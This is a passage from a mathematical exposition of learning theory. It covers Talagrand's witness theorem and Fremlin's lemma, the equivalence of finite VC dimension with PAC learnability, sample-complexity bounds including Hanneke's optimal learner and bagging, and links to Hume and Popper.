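On a sample from a witness, the class behaves exactly like the class of all subsets, because some concept fits any labeling of the points. The theorem is surprising because it rules out a class that fails mildly everywhere. If a class keeps shattering 1% of the points in large samples, it does so because it shatters almost every finite sample from some region of probability 1%.

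When half of the data comes from a disc and half from its bounding circle, the circle is a witness for the convex sets. For the finite subsets of $[0,1]$ under the uniform distribution, the whole interval is a witness. The subsets of horizontal segments in the unit square have no witness, because they shatter almost no pair of points.

A class can have a witness even if nearly all its members are small. In an example of Pestov's, for every $n$ we cut $[0,1]$ into $n$ intervals of length $1/n$ and take all unions of fewer than $\sqrt n$ of them. At $n=10{,}000$ each union has length below 0.01. But given any $k$ distinct points, we can choose $n>k^2$ so large that the points are all more than $2/n$ apart. Each point then has an interval to itself, and any selection of the points needs at most $k<\sqrt n$ intervals. The class is countable, yet it shatters every finite set of distinct points,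 so the whole of $[0,1]$ is a witness.

Witnesses need not be unique, and the union of two witnesses need not be a witness. Let the class consist of all finite subsets of $[0,1/2)$ together with all finite subsets of $[1/2,1]$, under the uniform distribution. Each half is a witness, but their union is not, because no concept contains points from both halves. This example will also show why the proof needs one of its less obvious steps.

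One direction of the theorem follows from the law of large numbers. If $A$ is a witness, about $\mu(A)n$ of the $n$ sample points fall in $A$, and with probability one the class shatters these points. The shattered fraction therefore doesn't tend to zero, and by the inequalities behind the entropy criteria the expected largest gap stays above roughly $\mu(A)/4$. The proof of the other direction must show that a witness exists, given only that the shattered fraction doesn't tend to zero.

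### From a shattered fraction to shattered tuples

Let $p_n$ be the probability that the class shatters $n$ random points. The first step is to show that $p_n\ge\alpha^n$ for every $n$, where $\alpha$ is the limit of the expected shattered fraction.

Draw a much longer sample of $N$ points and pick $n$ of them at random. The order of independent draws carries no information, so the chosen points are just another random sample of size $n$, and the class shatters them with probability $p_n$. Now let $d$ be the size of the largest shattered part of the long sample. Every subset of a shattered set is shattered, so it is enough that all $n$ choices land in this part. Given the long sample, that happens with probability

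$$\frac dN\cdot\frac{d-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{d-n+1}{N-n+1}.$$

This is the chance of drawing $n$ red balls in a row from an urn with $d$ red balls among $N$. With $N=1{,}000$, $d=500$ and $n=3$, it is 0.1246, compared with $0.5^3=0.125$. As $N$ grows with $n$ fixed, $d/N$ concentrates around $\alpha$ and the product tends to $\alpha^n$, so $p_n\ge\alpha^n$.

The probabilities also satisfy $p_{m+n}\le p_mp_n$, because if an $(m+n)$-tuple is shattered, so are its first $m$ points and its last $n$ points. By the multiplicative form of Fekete's lemma, $p_n^{1/n}$ converges to its infimum, which we call $r$. We have just seen that $r\ge\alpha$.

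Requiring $r$ to be positive is a strong condition. For lower layers and uniform points in the square, $p_n=1/n!$, since the heights have to decrease from left to right. This is less than one in three million at $n=10$, and it eventually falls below $\alpha^n$ for any positive $\alpha$. When restrictions on pairs of points are spread over the whole domain like this, long tuples almost never avoid them all. Fremlin's lemma shows that if $p_n$ falls only exponentially, then some region is free of restrictions.

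### Fremlin's lemma

Let $T_n$ be the set of shattered $n$-tuples. The lemma uses only two properties of these sets: reordering a tuple in $T_n$ gives another tuple in $T_n$, and keeping only $m$ of its points gives a tuple in $T_m$. For any measurable sets $T_n$ with these two properties, if the $n$-th root of the probability of $T_n$ tends to some $r>0$, then there is a set $A$ of probability $r$ such that, for every $n$, almost every $n$-tuple of points of $A$ lies in $T_n$. The lemma and the proof below follow the measure theorist David Fremlin's *Pointwise compact sets of measurable functions*.

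For a point $x$, let the slice $T_n^x$ be the set of $n$-tuples that are still in $T_{n+1}$ after we add $x$. The slices at $x$ have the same two properties, so the $n$-th root of the probability of $T_n^x$ converges to its infimum $r_x$. Since $T_n^x$ lies inside $T_n$, we have $r_x\le r$. A natural candidate for $A$ is the set of points with $r_x=r$, because adding such a point does not lower the exponential rate.

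This doesn't work yet for the class made from two halves. The shattered tuples are those within one half, so $p_n=2\cdot2^{-n}$ and $r=1/2$. The slice at any $x$ contains the tuples in the same half as $x$ and has probability $2^{-n}$, so $r_x=1/2$ for every $x$. The candidate is therefore all of $[0,1]$, which is not a witness, so we first have to choose between the halves.

**The minimal sequence.** Consider all sequences of measurable sets $U_n\subseteq T_n$ that have the same two properties and satisfy $\mu^n(U_n)\ge r^n$ for every $n$, where $\mu^n$ is the distribution of $n$ independent draws. We want a minimal sequence, one where no set of positive probability can be removed from any $U_n$ without breaking one of these conditions.

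To find a minimal sequence, we measure the size of a sequence by $\sum_n2^{-n}\mu^n(U_n)$ and start with the sets $T_n$. In round $k$, we replace the current sequence with an allowed sequence inside it whose size is within $2^{-k}$ of the smallest possible. We then intersect the sequences from all the rounds. The probabilities of shrinking sets converge to the probability of their intersection, so the intersection still satisfies the bound $r^n$. Any allowed sequence inside the intersection was also available in every round, so its size is at most $2^{-k}$ below that of the intersection, for every $k$. The intersection is therefore minimal. For the two halves, one minimal sequence consists of the tuples that lie in the left half.

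From now on, let $U_n$ be a minimal sequence with slices $U_n^x$ and rates $r_x$, and let $A$ be the set of points $x$ with $r_x=r$. In the example, $A is now the left half, up to a set of probability zero, because points on the right have empty slices.

**The set is large enough.** Suppose $\mu(A)<r$. As $s$ rises to $r$, the set of points with $r_x\ge s$ shrinks to $A$. So for some $s<r$, the points with $r_x\ge s$ have total probability less than $s$. At every other point, the slices eventually have probability at most $s^n$. Hence there is an $m$ such that, outside a set of probability at most $s$, this bound holds for all $n\ge m$.

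Write $u_n=\mu^n(U_n)$, and compute $u_{n+1}$ by averaging the probability of the slice $U_n^x$ over $x$. The well-behaved points contribute at most $s^n$. The others have total probability at most $s$, and their slices lie inside $U_n$, so they contribute at most $su_n$. For $n\ge m$ this gives

$$u_{n+1}\le s^n+s\,u_n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{u_{n+1}}{s^{n+1}}\le\frac{u_n}{s^n}+\frac1s.$$

The ratio $u_n/s^n$ thus grows at most linearly. But $u_n\ge r^n$, so the ratio is at least $(r/s)^n$, which grows exponentially. This contradiction shows that $\mu(A)\ge r$.

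**Almost every tuple of points of $A$ is shattered.** If $x$ lies in $A$, its slices have probability at least $r^n$ for every $n$, since $r_x$ is an infimum. They form an allowed sequence inside the minimal one, so $U_n^x$ equals $U_n$ up to a set of probability zero. Adding a point of $A$ to almost any tuple in $U_n$ therefore gives a tuple in $U_{n+1}$. Since the single points of $A$ lie in $U_1$, it follows by induction that almost every $n$-tuple of points of $A$ lies in $U_n$, so the class shatters it.

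Hence $\mu(A)^n\le\mu^n(T_n)$ for every $n$, so $\mu(A)=r$. This completes the proofs of the lemma and of Talagrand's theorem for sets.

We can also show that $\alpha=r$. The class shatters all the sample points that fall in $A$, so the shattered fraction tends to at least $r$, and we already had $r\ge\alpha$. No witness has probability greater than $r$, by the same inequality that bounded $\mu(A)$. The long-run shattered fraction of a class is therefore the probability of its largest witness. In the mixture of disc and circle, this fraction is one half because the circle has half of the probability.

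### Distributions on countably many points

A witness cannot contain an atom, which in a standard Borel space is a single point of positive probability. If $x$ has probability $p>0$, two independent draws both equal $x$ with probability $p^2$, and the class cannot shatter the pair $(x,x)$.

If countably many points carry all the probability, every set of positive probability contains an atom, so there are no witnesses. Every class is then Glivenko–Cantelli, including the class of all subsets of the domain. Pestov draws this corollary from Talagrand's theorem and notes that Benedek and Itai found it independently in 1991 and studied it in detail.

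A direct proof is shorter and gives numbers. Let $p_x$ be the probability of the point $x$. Over all subsets, the largest gap is again half the sum of the gaps at the single points. The frequency of $x$ has variance at most $p_x/n$, and its average distance from $p_x$ is at most $2p_x$, so

$$\mathbb E D_n(\mathcal C,\mu)\le\frac12\sum_x\min\Big(2p_x,\sqrt{p_x/n}\Big).$$

Each term tends to zero as $n$ grows. No term exceeds $2p_x$, and these bounds have a finite sum, so the total also tends to zero. When the points have probabilities $1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$, the bound is at most $1.21/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 observations, the largest error in frequency over all subsets is therefore at most about 0.012 on average.

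For other atomic distributions the sample needed can be as large as we like. The block construction that showed this for the finite subsets of $\mathbb N$ works for any class that shatters every finite subset of some infinite set. Pestov proves that for any such class, any accuracies $\varepsilon_k$ that decrease to zero, and any non-decreasing function $f$ that grows at least linearly, there is an atomic distribution under which every learning rule needs at least on the order of $f(1/\varepsilon_k)$ examples to reach accuracy $\varepsilon_k$. The function $f$ can even grow faster than any computable function.

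Convergence can also be slow when the distribution has no atoms. We can replace each point of the domain with a copy of $[0,1]$ and each concept $C$ with $C\times[0,1]$, and spread the probability of each point uniformly over its copy. The new distribution is non-atomic, but the frequencies behave as before. There is still no witness, because no concept separates two points in the same copy, and any region of positive probability contains many such pairs.

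At the other extreme, some classes are Glivenko–Cantelli only for purely atomic distributions. In 1992 Eduardo Sontag built a neural network with one adjustable weight $w$, which classifies a real number $x$ by the sign of $\cos(wx)$. It shatters every rationally independent tuple. A tuple $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is rationally independent if no combination of $1,x_1,\dots,x_n$ with rational coefficients, not all zero, equals zero. Under a non-atomic distribution, almost every tuple has this property. If the first $n-1$ points are rationally independent, each rational relation rules out only one value for the last point, and there are only countably many relations, so the excluded values have probability zero. Hence if $\mu$ has a non-atomic part, that part supplies a witness. Pestov concludes that the network is Glivenko–Cantelli for $\mu$ exactly when $\mu$ is purely atomic.

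### Bounded functions: two levels

For functions, uniform convergence means that sample averages converge to expectations uniformly over the class. A function can take many values, so the criterion needs two levels $\alpha<\beta$. (Here $\alpha$ is no longer the shattered fraction.) Caramanis states Talagrand's result for classes whose members all lie, in absolute value, below one function with a finite mean. Such a class fails to be Glivenko–Cantelli exactly when there are levels $\alpha<\beta$ and a set $B$ of positive probability such that, for every $n$ and almost all points $x_1,\dots,x_n,y_1,\dots,y_n$ of $B$, some function $f$ in the class satisfies

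$$f(x_i)<\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad f(y_i)>\beta\qquad\text{for all }i.$$

Fremlin calls a class "stable" if there is no such $B$, with a definition that differs only in allowing equality.

The continuous functions on $[0,1]$ with values between $-1$ and 1 fail this test under the uniform distribution. Given distinct points, some continuous function equals $-1$ at every $x_i$ and 1 at every $y_i$, so the whole interval serves as $B$ for any two levels strictly between $-1$ and 1. If the slope is also limited to at most 1 in absolute value, any point where a function is below $\alpha$ is more than $\beta-\alpha$ away from any point where it is above $\beta$. Any $B$ of positive probability has positive probability within some interval shorter than $\beta-\alpha$, and when all the points fall in this interval, no function in the class separates them. The restricted class is therefore Glivenko–Cantelli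 for every distribution on $[0,1]$.

The gap between the levels has to stay fixed while $n$ grows. For a nonempty finite set $C$, let $f_C$ equal $1/|C|$ on $C$ and 0 elsewhere. For any distinct points $x_i$ and $y_i$, some $f_C$ is zero at every $x_i$ and positive at every $y_i$. But the class of all $f_C$ is Glivenko–Cantelli under the uniform distribution, because each $f_C$ has expectation zero and its average over a sample of $n$ distinct points is at most $1/n$. The two-level condition fails because a function in the class can exceed a given level $\beta>0$ at fewer than $1/\beta$ points.

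If the relevant sets are measurable, such a set $B$ also prevents uniform convergence, by the random-sign argument for shattered parts. We can choose $f$ to be above $\beta$ at the sample points of $B$ with sign $+1$ and below $\alpha$ at those with sign $-1$. Each sample point in $B$ then contributes at least $(\beta-\alpha)/2$ on average, so the Rademacher complexity is at least $\mu(B)(\beta-\alpha)/2$ at every sample size.

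The criterion for functions does not need the extra measurability condition if "almost all" refers to outer probability, the smallest probability of a measurable set that contains the given one. For sets, with levels between 0 and 1, the condition requires only a concept that contains the $y_i$ and omits the $x_i$. Reordering the points, or leaving some out, gives every other labelling of $n$ points for almost all tuples in this sense. If the sets of tuples are measurable, almost every tuple admits all these labellings at once, and $B$ is a witness. Without measurability, we cannot combine the labellings this way, because two sets can each have outer probability 1 and still have no point in common.

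Fremlin's proof that an unstable bounded class is not Glivenko–Cantelli avoids random signs for this reason. It uses a lemma of Talagrand's that provides two functions $h_0$ and $h_1$ on the whole domain, where $h_1$ has the larger expectation. For every $k$, the tuples for which some function in the class lies below $h_0$ at $k$ points and above $h_1$ at $k$ others form a set of full outer probability. The proof divides an infinite sample into pairs of blocks, each pair much longer than everything before it. For infinitely many pairs, some function in the class is low on the first block and high on the second, so its running average rises by at least a fixed amount. If the averages converged uniformly, these rises would shrink to zero.

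Talagrand's original proofs were difficult. *The Glivenko-Cantelli problem, ten years later* (1996) simplified them, concentrating on cases that avoid the involved analysis of measurability. Pestov points out that one proof in the paper starts by implicitly using the fact that a uniformly bounded Glivenko–Cantelli class of functions is totally bounded. This means that, for any given distance, the class contains finitely many functions such that every function in the class is within that average distance of at least one of them. Vidyasagar's textbook had proved this for classes of sets but did not settle whether it also held for functions.

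## From uniform convergence to learning

Learning from examples requires comparing the errors of many concepts, and each error is the probability of a set. If empirical measures converge uniformly over these sets, every consistent rule succeeds.

### Every consistent rule learns

Let $T$ be the target. The error set of a concept $C$ is $C\,\triangle\,T$, the set of points that $C$ mislabels. The learner can count the sample points in this set but has to estimate its probability, which is the error of $C$.

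As we saw with random signs, the error sets have the same Rademacher complexity as the class, so they converge uniformly whenever the concepts do. Counting labellings leads to the same conclusion. On a fixed sample, replacing $C$ with $C\,\triangle\,T$ flips the labels of only the points in $T$, so concepts that label the sample differently still do so after the change. The error sets therefore have the same growth function and VC dimension as the class. For half-lines and the target $(-\infty,0.5]$, the error sets are intervals with one end at 0.5. Intervals in general have VC dimension 2, but these have dimension 1, like the half-lines.

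A consistent rule returns a concept $H$ with no mistakes on the sample. Its error set has frequency 0, so its error is at most the largest gap over the error sets. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and $n\ge d$, the earlier bounds give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mu(H\,\triangle\,T)\le2R_n(\mathcal C)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(en/d)}n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

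With $d=10$ and 100,000 examples, the error is below 0.05 with 95% confidence, no matter how the rule chooses among the concepts that fit.

The bound is also the same for every target, as PAC learning requires. A class that is Glivenko–Cantelli for $\mu$ is therefore consistently learnable under $\mu$, and a uniform Glivenko–Cantelli class is consistently learnable under all distributions with the same sample size. The converse fails for a single distribution, as we saw in the example of the finite subsets of $[0,1]$.

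### When the target is outside the class

Suppose we fit half-lines to uniform data on $[0,1]$, but the target is the interval $[0.2,0.9]$. The best half-line ends at 0.9 and has error 0.2. In a large sample every half-line makes mistakes, so none is consistent with the sample. Empirical risk minimisation instead returns a concept $\hat H$ that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

Let $C^*$ be a concept with the smallest true error, and let $D$ be the largest gap over the error sets. Then

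$$\mu(\hat H\triangle T)\le\mu_n(\hat H\triangle T)+D\le\mu_n(C^*\triangle T)+D\le\mu(C^*\triangle T)+2D.$$

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because $\hat H$ makes no more mistakes on the sample than $C^*$. If no concept attains the infimum of the error, the same argument works with a concept whose error is arbitrarily close to it.

The factor 2 is larger than necessary. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, uses Hoeffding's inequality for the last step. Because $C^*$ does not depend on the sample, a bound for one event is enough. With $d=10$ and 100,000 examples, this reduces the guaranteed distance to the best concept from 0.099 to 0.054.

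The argument also covers noisy labels, where the same point can carry different labels on different draws. We draw pairs $(x,y)$ from a joint distribution, and the error set of a concept $C$ consists of the pairs whose label $y$ disagrees with $C$. The error sets again pick out as many subsets of any labelled sample as the concepts produce labellings. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, work out this case in full, including the measurability assumptions that most proofs leave unstated. Agnostic learning, which makes no assumptions about the labels, guarantees low error only relative to the best concept. If the labels are fair coin flips, every concept has error one half, so a learner can meet the guarantee and still predict no better than chance.

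### The equivalence theorem

For a concept class that satisfies suitable measurability conditions, the following are equivalent:

- The VC dimension is finite.
- The class is uniformly Glivenko–Cantelli.
- The class is distribution-free consistently learnable.
- The class is distribution-free PAC learnable.

In 1989, Blumer and colleagues used the uniform convergence theorem of Vapnik and Chervonenkis to prove that a concept class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Textbooks often call this result the fundamental theorem of statistical learning.

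We prove that each condition implies the next and that the last implies the first. The first implies the second by the 1971 theorem, and the second implies the third by the argument about error sets. The third implies the fourth provided at least one consistent rule exists. We define one by choosing, for each labelled sample that some concept fits, a concept that fits it.

Pestov notes that the proof uses measurability in two places, to derive uniform convergence from finite dimension and to make these picks measurably. The conditions matter, since Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, construct a class of dimension 1 with a consistent rule that fails. The remaining step, from PAC learnability back to finite dimension, needs no such condition.

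### Averaging over all labellings

Suppose the class shatters a set of $2n$ points, and let $\mu$ be uniform on this set. Take any learning rule. For each of the $2^{2n}$ labellings, pick one concept that produces it, and choose the target uniformly at random from these concepts. This amounts to labelling the points by independent fair coin flips.

After $n$ examples, at least $n$ of the points have not appeared. The next random point is therefore new with probability at least one half. Its label is a coin flip independent of everything the rule has received, so the rule's answer is wrong there with probability exactly one half. The error, averaged over targets and samples, is at least

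$$\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac14.$$

An average of at least 1/4 over the targets means that for some particular target $T$ the expected error is at least 1/4. Let $q$ be the probability that the error for this target exceeds 1/8. The error is never more than 1, so

$$\frac14\le q+\frac{1-q}8,$$

which gives $q\ge1/7$. For every rule there is thus a target for which $n$ examples leave an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

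A class of infinite VC dimension shatters sets of $2n$ points for every $n$, so no sample size guarantees error at most 1/8 with confidence above 6/7. This completes the cycle of implications. The argument doesn't assume that the rule returns a set in the class, so rules that return other sets also fail. Randomized rules fail too.

The bad target and distribution depend on $n$ and on the learning rule, so a class of infinite VC dimension can still be learnable under each fixed distribution. The finite subsets of $\mathbb N$ are an example. Convex polygons also have infinite VC dimension, and Blumer and colleagues show that they are learnable if the number of examples may grow with the number of edges of the target.

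### The least data that any rule needs

A variant of the averaging argument gives a lower bound for classes of finite dimension $d\ge2$. Take a shattered set of $d$ points, give one of them probability $1-p$, and divide $p=(d-1)/(4n)$ equally among the other $d-1$. On average, $(d-1)/4$ of the $n$ draws land on these rare points, so by Markov's inequality the sample contains fewer than half of the rare points with probability at least one half.

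When that happens, by the averaging argument, the rule mislabels more than an eighth of the rare points for some target with conditional probability at least 1/7. The error then exceeds $p/8=(d-1)/(32n)$, which happens with overall probability at least 1/14. Therefore, for $\varepsilon\le1/8$, any rule that achieves error $\varepsilon$ with confidence above 13/14 needs more than $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ examples.

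Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. The previous best lower bound did not divide the dimension $d$ by $\varepsilon$. The $\ln(1/\delta)$ term arises because a sample can miss a small region where two concepts differ, and then no rule can tell which is the target.

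### Why one mistake is enough

The uniform convergence bound requires a sample of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, but this lower bound is only of order $1/\varepsilon$. When the target is in the class, $1/\varepsilon$ is the correct order, because the target makes no mistakes and so a single mistake rules out a concept. A fixed concept with error above 0.01 fits 299 random examples with probability below 5%, whereas estimating its error to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 examples by Hoeffding's inequality.

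With noisy labels, a learner may have to distinguish a concept with error 0.30 from one with error 0.31. Both make many mistakes, so their observed error rates on $n$ examples fluctuate by order $1/\sqrt n$. An error rate $\varepsilon$ near zero fluctuates much less, because the number of mistakes has mean $n\varepsilon$ and standard deviation at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$.

For a whole class, the ghost sample turns this into a proof. Suppose some concept fits the first sample but has error above $\varepsilon$. By Chebyshev's inequality, if $n\ge8/\varepsilon$, it makes at least $\varepsilon n/2$ mistakes on the ghost sample with probability at least one half. Now swap the members of each pair at random. If a concept makes $k$ mistakes on the double sample, all of them end up in the ghost half with probability at most $2^{-k}$. Adding over the labellings of the double sample gives

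$$P(\text{some consistent concept has error above }\varepsilon)\le2\,m(2n)\,2^{-\varepsilon n/2}.$$

The exponent contains $\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon^2$. Using the Sauer–Shelah bound on $m(2n)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$, we find that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every consistent concept has error at most

$$\frac2n\Big(d\log_2\frac{2en}d+\log_2\frac2\delta\Big).$$

With $d=10$ and 100,000 examples this is 0.0033, about a fifteenth of what uniform convergence alone guarantees. Blumer and colleagues express it as a sufficient sample size for any consistent rule,

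$$n\ge\max\Big(\frac4\varepsilon\log_2\frac2\delta,\ \frac{8d}\varepsilon\log_2\frac{13}\varepsilon\Big).$$

Their example of rectangles shows that a direct argument can require far fewer examples than the general formula. The task is to learn which heights and weights people call a medium build, assuming the concept is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The learner returns the smallest such rectangle around the positive examples, which always lies inside the target. If the target has probability below $\varepsilon$, the error is also below $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, we can mark off a strip of probability $\varepsilon/4$ inside the target along each side. If every strip contains an example, the error is at most $\varepsilon$. Some strip is empty with probability at most $4(1-\varepsilon/4)^n$, so $(4/\varepsilon)\ln(4/\delta)$ examples are enough. For error 0.05 at 95% confidence,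 that is 351 examples, compared with 5,135 from the general formula.

Noise-free labels do not guarantee the faster rate if the target is outside the class. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) show that for a fixed but arbitrary target, the number of examples needed depends on the diameter $K$ of the class, the largest number of points on which two concepts disagree. If $K$ is infinite, as it is for half-lines, some targets still require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, because a target that labels a huge set of points irregularly looks just like noise on a sample that almost never repeats a point. If $K$ is finite, memorising labels helps, and for fixed $d$ and $\delta$ at most order $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$ examples are needed, up to logarithms. Some classes do require this many.

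### The missing logarithm

For a target in the class, the upper bound for consistent rules is larger than the lower bound for all rules by a factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ in the term containing $d$. A small example shows that the factor is real. Let the domain have 101 points and let the class consist of all one-point sets, so its VC dimension is 1. Choose the target $\{x_0\}$ at random, and let $\mu$ be uniform on the other 100 points.

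Every label in the sample is 0. Any wrong set $\{x\}$ in the class has error 0.01, so the rule must identify $x_0$ to achieve a smaller error. The only evidence for $x_0$ is that it has not appeared in the sample, which is also true of every other unseen point. After 300 examples, about five other points remain unseen, and the rule succeeds about one time in five. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 680 examples.

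A learner can identify the target here only after nearly all the other points have appeared, which takes on the order of $N\ln N$ draws for $N$ points. With $N$ about $1/\varepsilon$, this is $(1/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The logarithm is therefore unavoidable for any rule that must output a member of this class, consistent or not. However, the empty set, which is not in the class, has error zero.

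Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the logarithm for every class by allowing such answers. The method trains one consistent rule on many overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. In the example, the majority vote of three different one-point sets is the empty set, because no point lies in more than one of them.

The procedure for forming the parts first divides the data into four blocks $S_0,S_1,S_2,S_3$ of about equal size. It makes three copies of $S_0$ and attaches a different pair of the other blocks to each. It then subdivides $S_0$ in the same way within each copy, keeping the attached blocks, until at most three points remain to be divided. From 1,024 examples, this produces 243 training sets.

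Let $h_1$ be the majority vote from the copy without $S_1$, and let $p$ be its error. Since $h_1$ does not depend on $S_1$, about $pn/4$ points of $S_1$ fall where $h_1$ is wrong. Any concept $g$ from the other two copies fits all of them. By the bound for consistent concepts, $g$ is wrong on at most a fraction of order $\frac{d}{pn}\ln\frac{pn}d$ of that region. Multiplying by $p$, we find that $h_1$ and $g$ are both wrong with probability of order

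$$\frac dn\ln\frac{pn}d.$$

Ignoring the terms with $\delta$, $p$ is at most a constant times $d/n$ by induction, so the logarithm is bounded by a constant. Where the overall vote is wrong, at least one of the three partial votes is wrong, and so are at least a quarter of the concepts from the other two copies. If we pick a partial vote at random and then a random concept from the other two copies, both are therefore wrong there with probability at least 1/12. The overall error is thus at most 12 times the average probability that both members of such a pair are wrong.

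The resulting error is at most $\frac{1800}{n+1}\big(d+\ln\frac{18}\delta\big)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This matches the lower bound up to a constant. Hans Simon had nearly matched it shortly before with a vote over independent samples. But the constant is so large that the bound for ordinary consistent rules is smaller until there are more than $10^{270}$ examples per unit of dimension. The large constant comes from the proof, and the method's actual error may be much smaller.

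Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging, a much older method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is also optimal. Bagging trains a rule on each of several random subsamples of the data and takes a majority vote. A logarithmic number of subsamples is enough, while Hanneke's construction needs a number that grows like a power of $n$.

| Task, for VC dimension $d$ | Order of the sample size |
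|---|---|
| Estimate every probability to within $\varepsilon$ | $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Come within $\varepsilon$ of the best concept, any labels | $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Target in the class, any consistent rule | $(d\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ |
| Target in the class, best rule | $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ |

The third row is an upper bound that some classes attain, and the other rows give the exact order in the worst case. Empirical risk minimisation achieves the order in the second row, by the chaining argument. No rule can improve on that order when labels are arbitrary, because any rule's error can exceed the best concept's by at least $\sqrt{d/(320n)}$ with probability at least 1/64, by a theorem that Sutherland cites.

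### Computer-checked proofs

The *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a library for the proof assistant Lean 4, contains a computer-checked proof of the central equivalence. It was written through an AI-driven proof search under human guidance. Its main theorem shows that PAC learnability is equivalent to finite VC dimension, to a polynomial bound on the growth function, and to Rademacher complexity that tends to zero uniformly over all distributions. It is also equivalent to being able to compress every labelled sample to a bounded number of examples and recover all its labels from them. The theorem does not include consistent learnability as a separate condition.

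The checking also showed that the ghost-sample argument works under a weaker measurability condition than Krapp and Wirth's (Gupta, 2026, *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*). Two other projects cover parts of the theory. *No-Free-Lunch Theorem for ML* (2026) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that every learning algorithm fails on some distribution, and *FormalSLT*, another Lean library, contains bounds for empirical risk minimisation.

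### What the theorem implies about induction

David Hume asked what justifies the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The averaging argument is a simple case of this problem. If all labellings are possible and equally likely, the labels of the observed points carry no information about the rest, and every rule is right half the time on average on new points. Sutherland connects the argument to Hume but rejects the conclusion that all learning methods are equally good in practice, since the world does not label its points uniformly at random.

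A class of finite VC dimension makes learning possible because it excludes most labellings of any large enough sample before the data are seen. The theorem bounds the number of examples needed to learn with a given class, but the choice of class needs a separate justification.

The VC dimension measures how varied the concepts in a class are as a family, so a preference for low dimension is not a preference for simple concepts. For any set $T$, however complicated, replacing every concept $C$ with $C\,\triangle\,T$ leaves the dimension unchanged, and the class that contains only $T$ has dimension 0.

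The bounds assume a class that does not depend on the sample, so we must choose the class before seeing the labels. Otherwise we could always take the class whose only member is the set of sample points labelled 1, which has VC dimension 0 and fits the sample perfectly.

Future cases must also come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose the target is $(-\infty,2.5]$ and the examples are uniform on $[0,1]$. All labels are 1, and the half-line rule returns $(-\infty,m]$ with $m\le1$. This half-line does well on new points from $[0,1]$ but is wrong half the time on uniform points from $[2,3]$. Independence matters too, because a thousand copies of one random observation contain no more information than the first.

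The bound on error sets holds for every target, including targets outside the class. If a half-line fits a large sample perfectly, the target is probably close to that half-line, even if the target is some other kind of set. A perfect fit is therefore evidence that the hypothesis predicts accurately, but it is evidence that the hypothesis is true only under further assumptions.

### Popper and falsifiability

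The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must risk refutation, and that theories are better when they exclude more possible observations. Finite VC dimension looks like a version of this idea, since a class that shatters every sample excludes nothing, but Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009) found in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* that the two differ.

Popper defined the dimension of a theory as the largest number $d$ such that no $d$ observations can refute it. For a class of sets, this is one less than the size of the smallest set that the class fails to shatter, whereas the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that it shatters. Half-spaces in $\mathbb R^k$ with $k\ge2$ shatter any two distinct points but not three points on a line, so their Popper dimension is 2, while their VC dimension is $k+1$.

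Corfield and colleagues also point out that Popper treated sine curves as simple, though the sets where $\sin(2\pi tx)>0$ have infinite VC dimension. Their claim that this class shatters every finite set of distinct points is too strong, because no $t$ gives the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels 1, 1, 0 and 1. If the first two sines are positive and the third is not, the angle $2\pi t$ lies between 60° and 90°, up to full turns, and the fourth sine is negative. Four well-chosen observations can therefore refute the hypothesis that some sine curve gives the labels, but a random sample from a continuous distribution almost never can.

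They offer two readings. Popper may simply have made a mistake, and some evidence for this is that he gave dimension five to the theory that planets move in ellipses, though three positions on a straight line would refute it. Or he may have been describing a different activity, in which scientists choose their tests to expose a theory's weaknesses, while statistical learning theory deals with data that arrive at random. The second reading explains the sine example well, because the two dimensions differ there in who chooses the points.

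Seldin and Schölkopf (2013) develop this reading in *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension*. They look for a closer match to Popper in learning with membership queries, where the learner picks a point and asks for its label. The exclusion dimension belongs to that setting, and they derive relations between it and the Popper and VC dimensions.

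A disagreement remains about what successful tests establish. Popper denied that passing them makes a theory more probable, and Corfield and colleagues find it odd that *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* never discusses how far we can trust a well-tested theory's predictions. They suggest that bounds on future error could have filled this gap in a way Popper might have accepted, because such bounds concern a theory's probable accuracy and assign no probability to its being true.

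## Learning under a known distribution

Suppose the learner knows the distribution $\mu$ exactly. It can then compute the probability of every set, so it only has to estimate which concept produced the labels. The difficulty of this task depends on how many substantially different concepts the class contains.

In *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991), Benedek and Itai proved that a class is PAC learnable under $\mu$ exactly when it is totally bounded. This means that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, finitely many balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the class, where the distance between two concepts $C$ and $D$ is $\mu(C\,\triangle\,D)$. Kulkarni pointed out that this condition is the same as finite metric entropy, a notion already studied in other fields.

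### Choosing from a finite cover

Let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of concepts in the class such that every concept lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. (If a cover uses sets from outside the class, we can replace each useful one with a nearby concept, which at most doubles the distance.)

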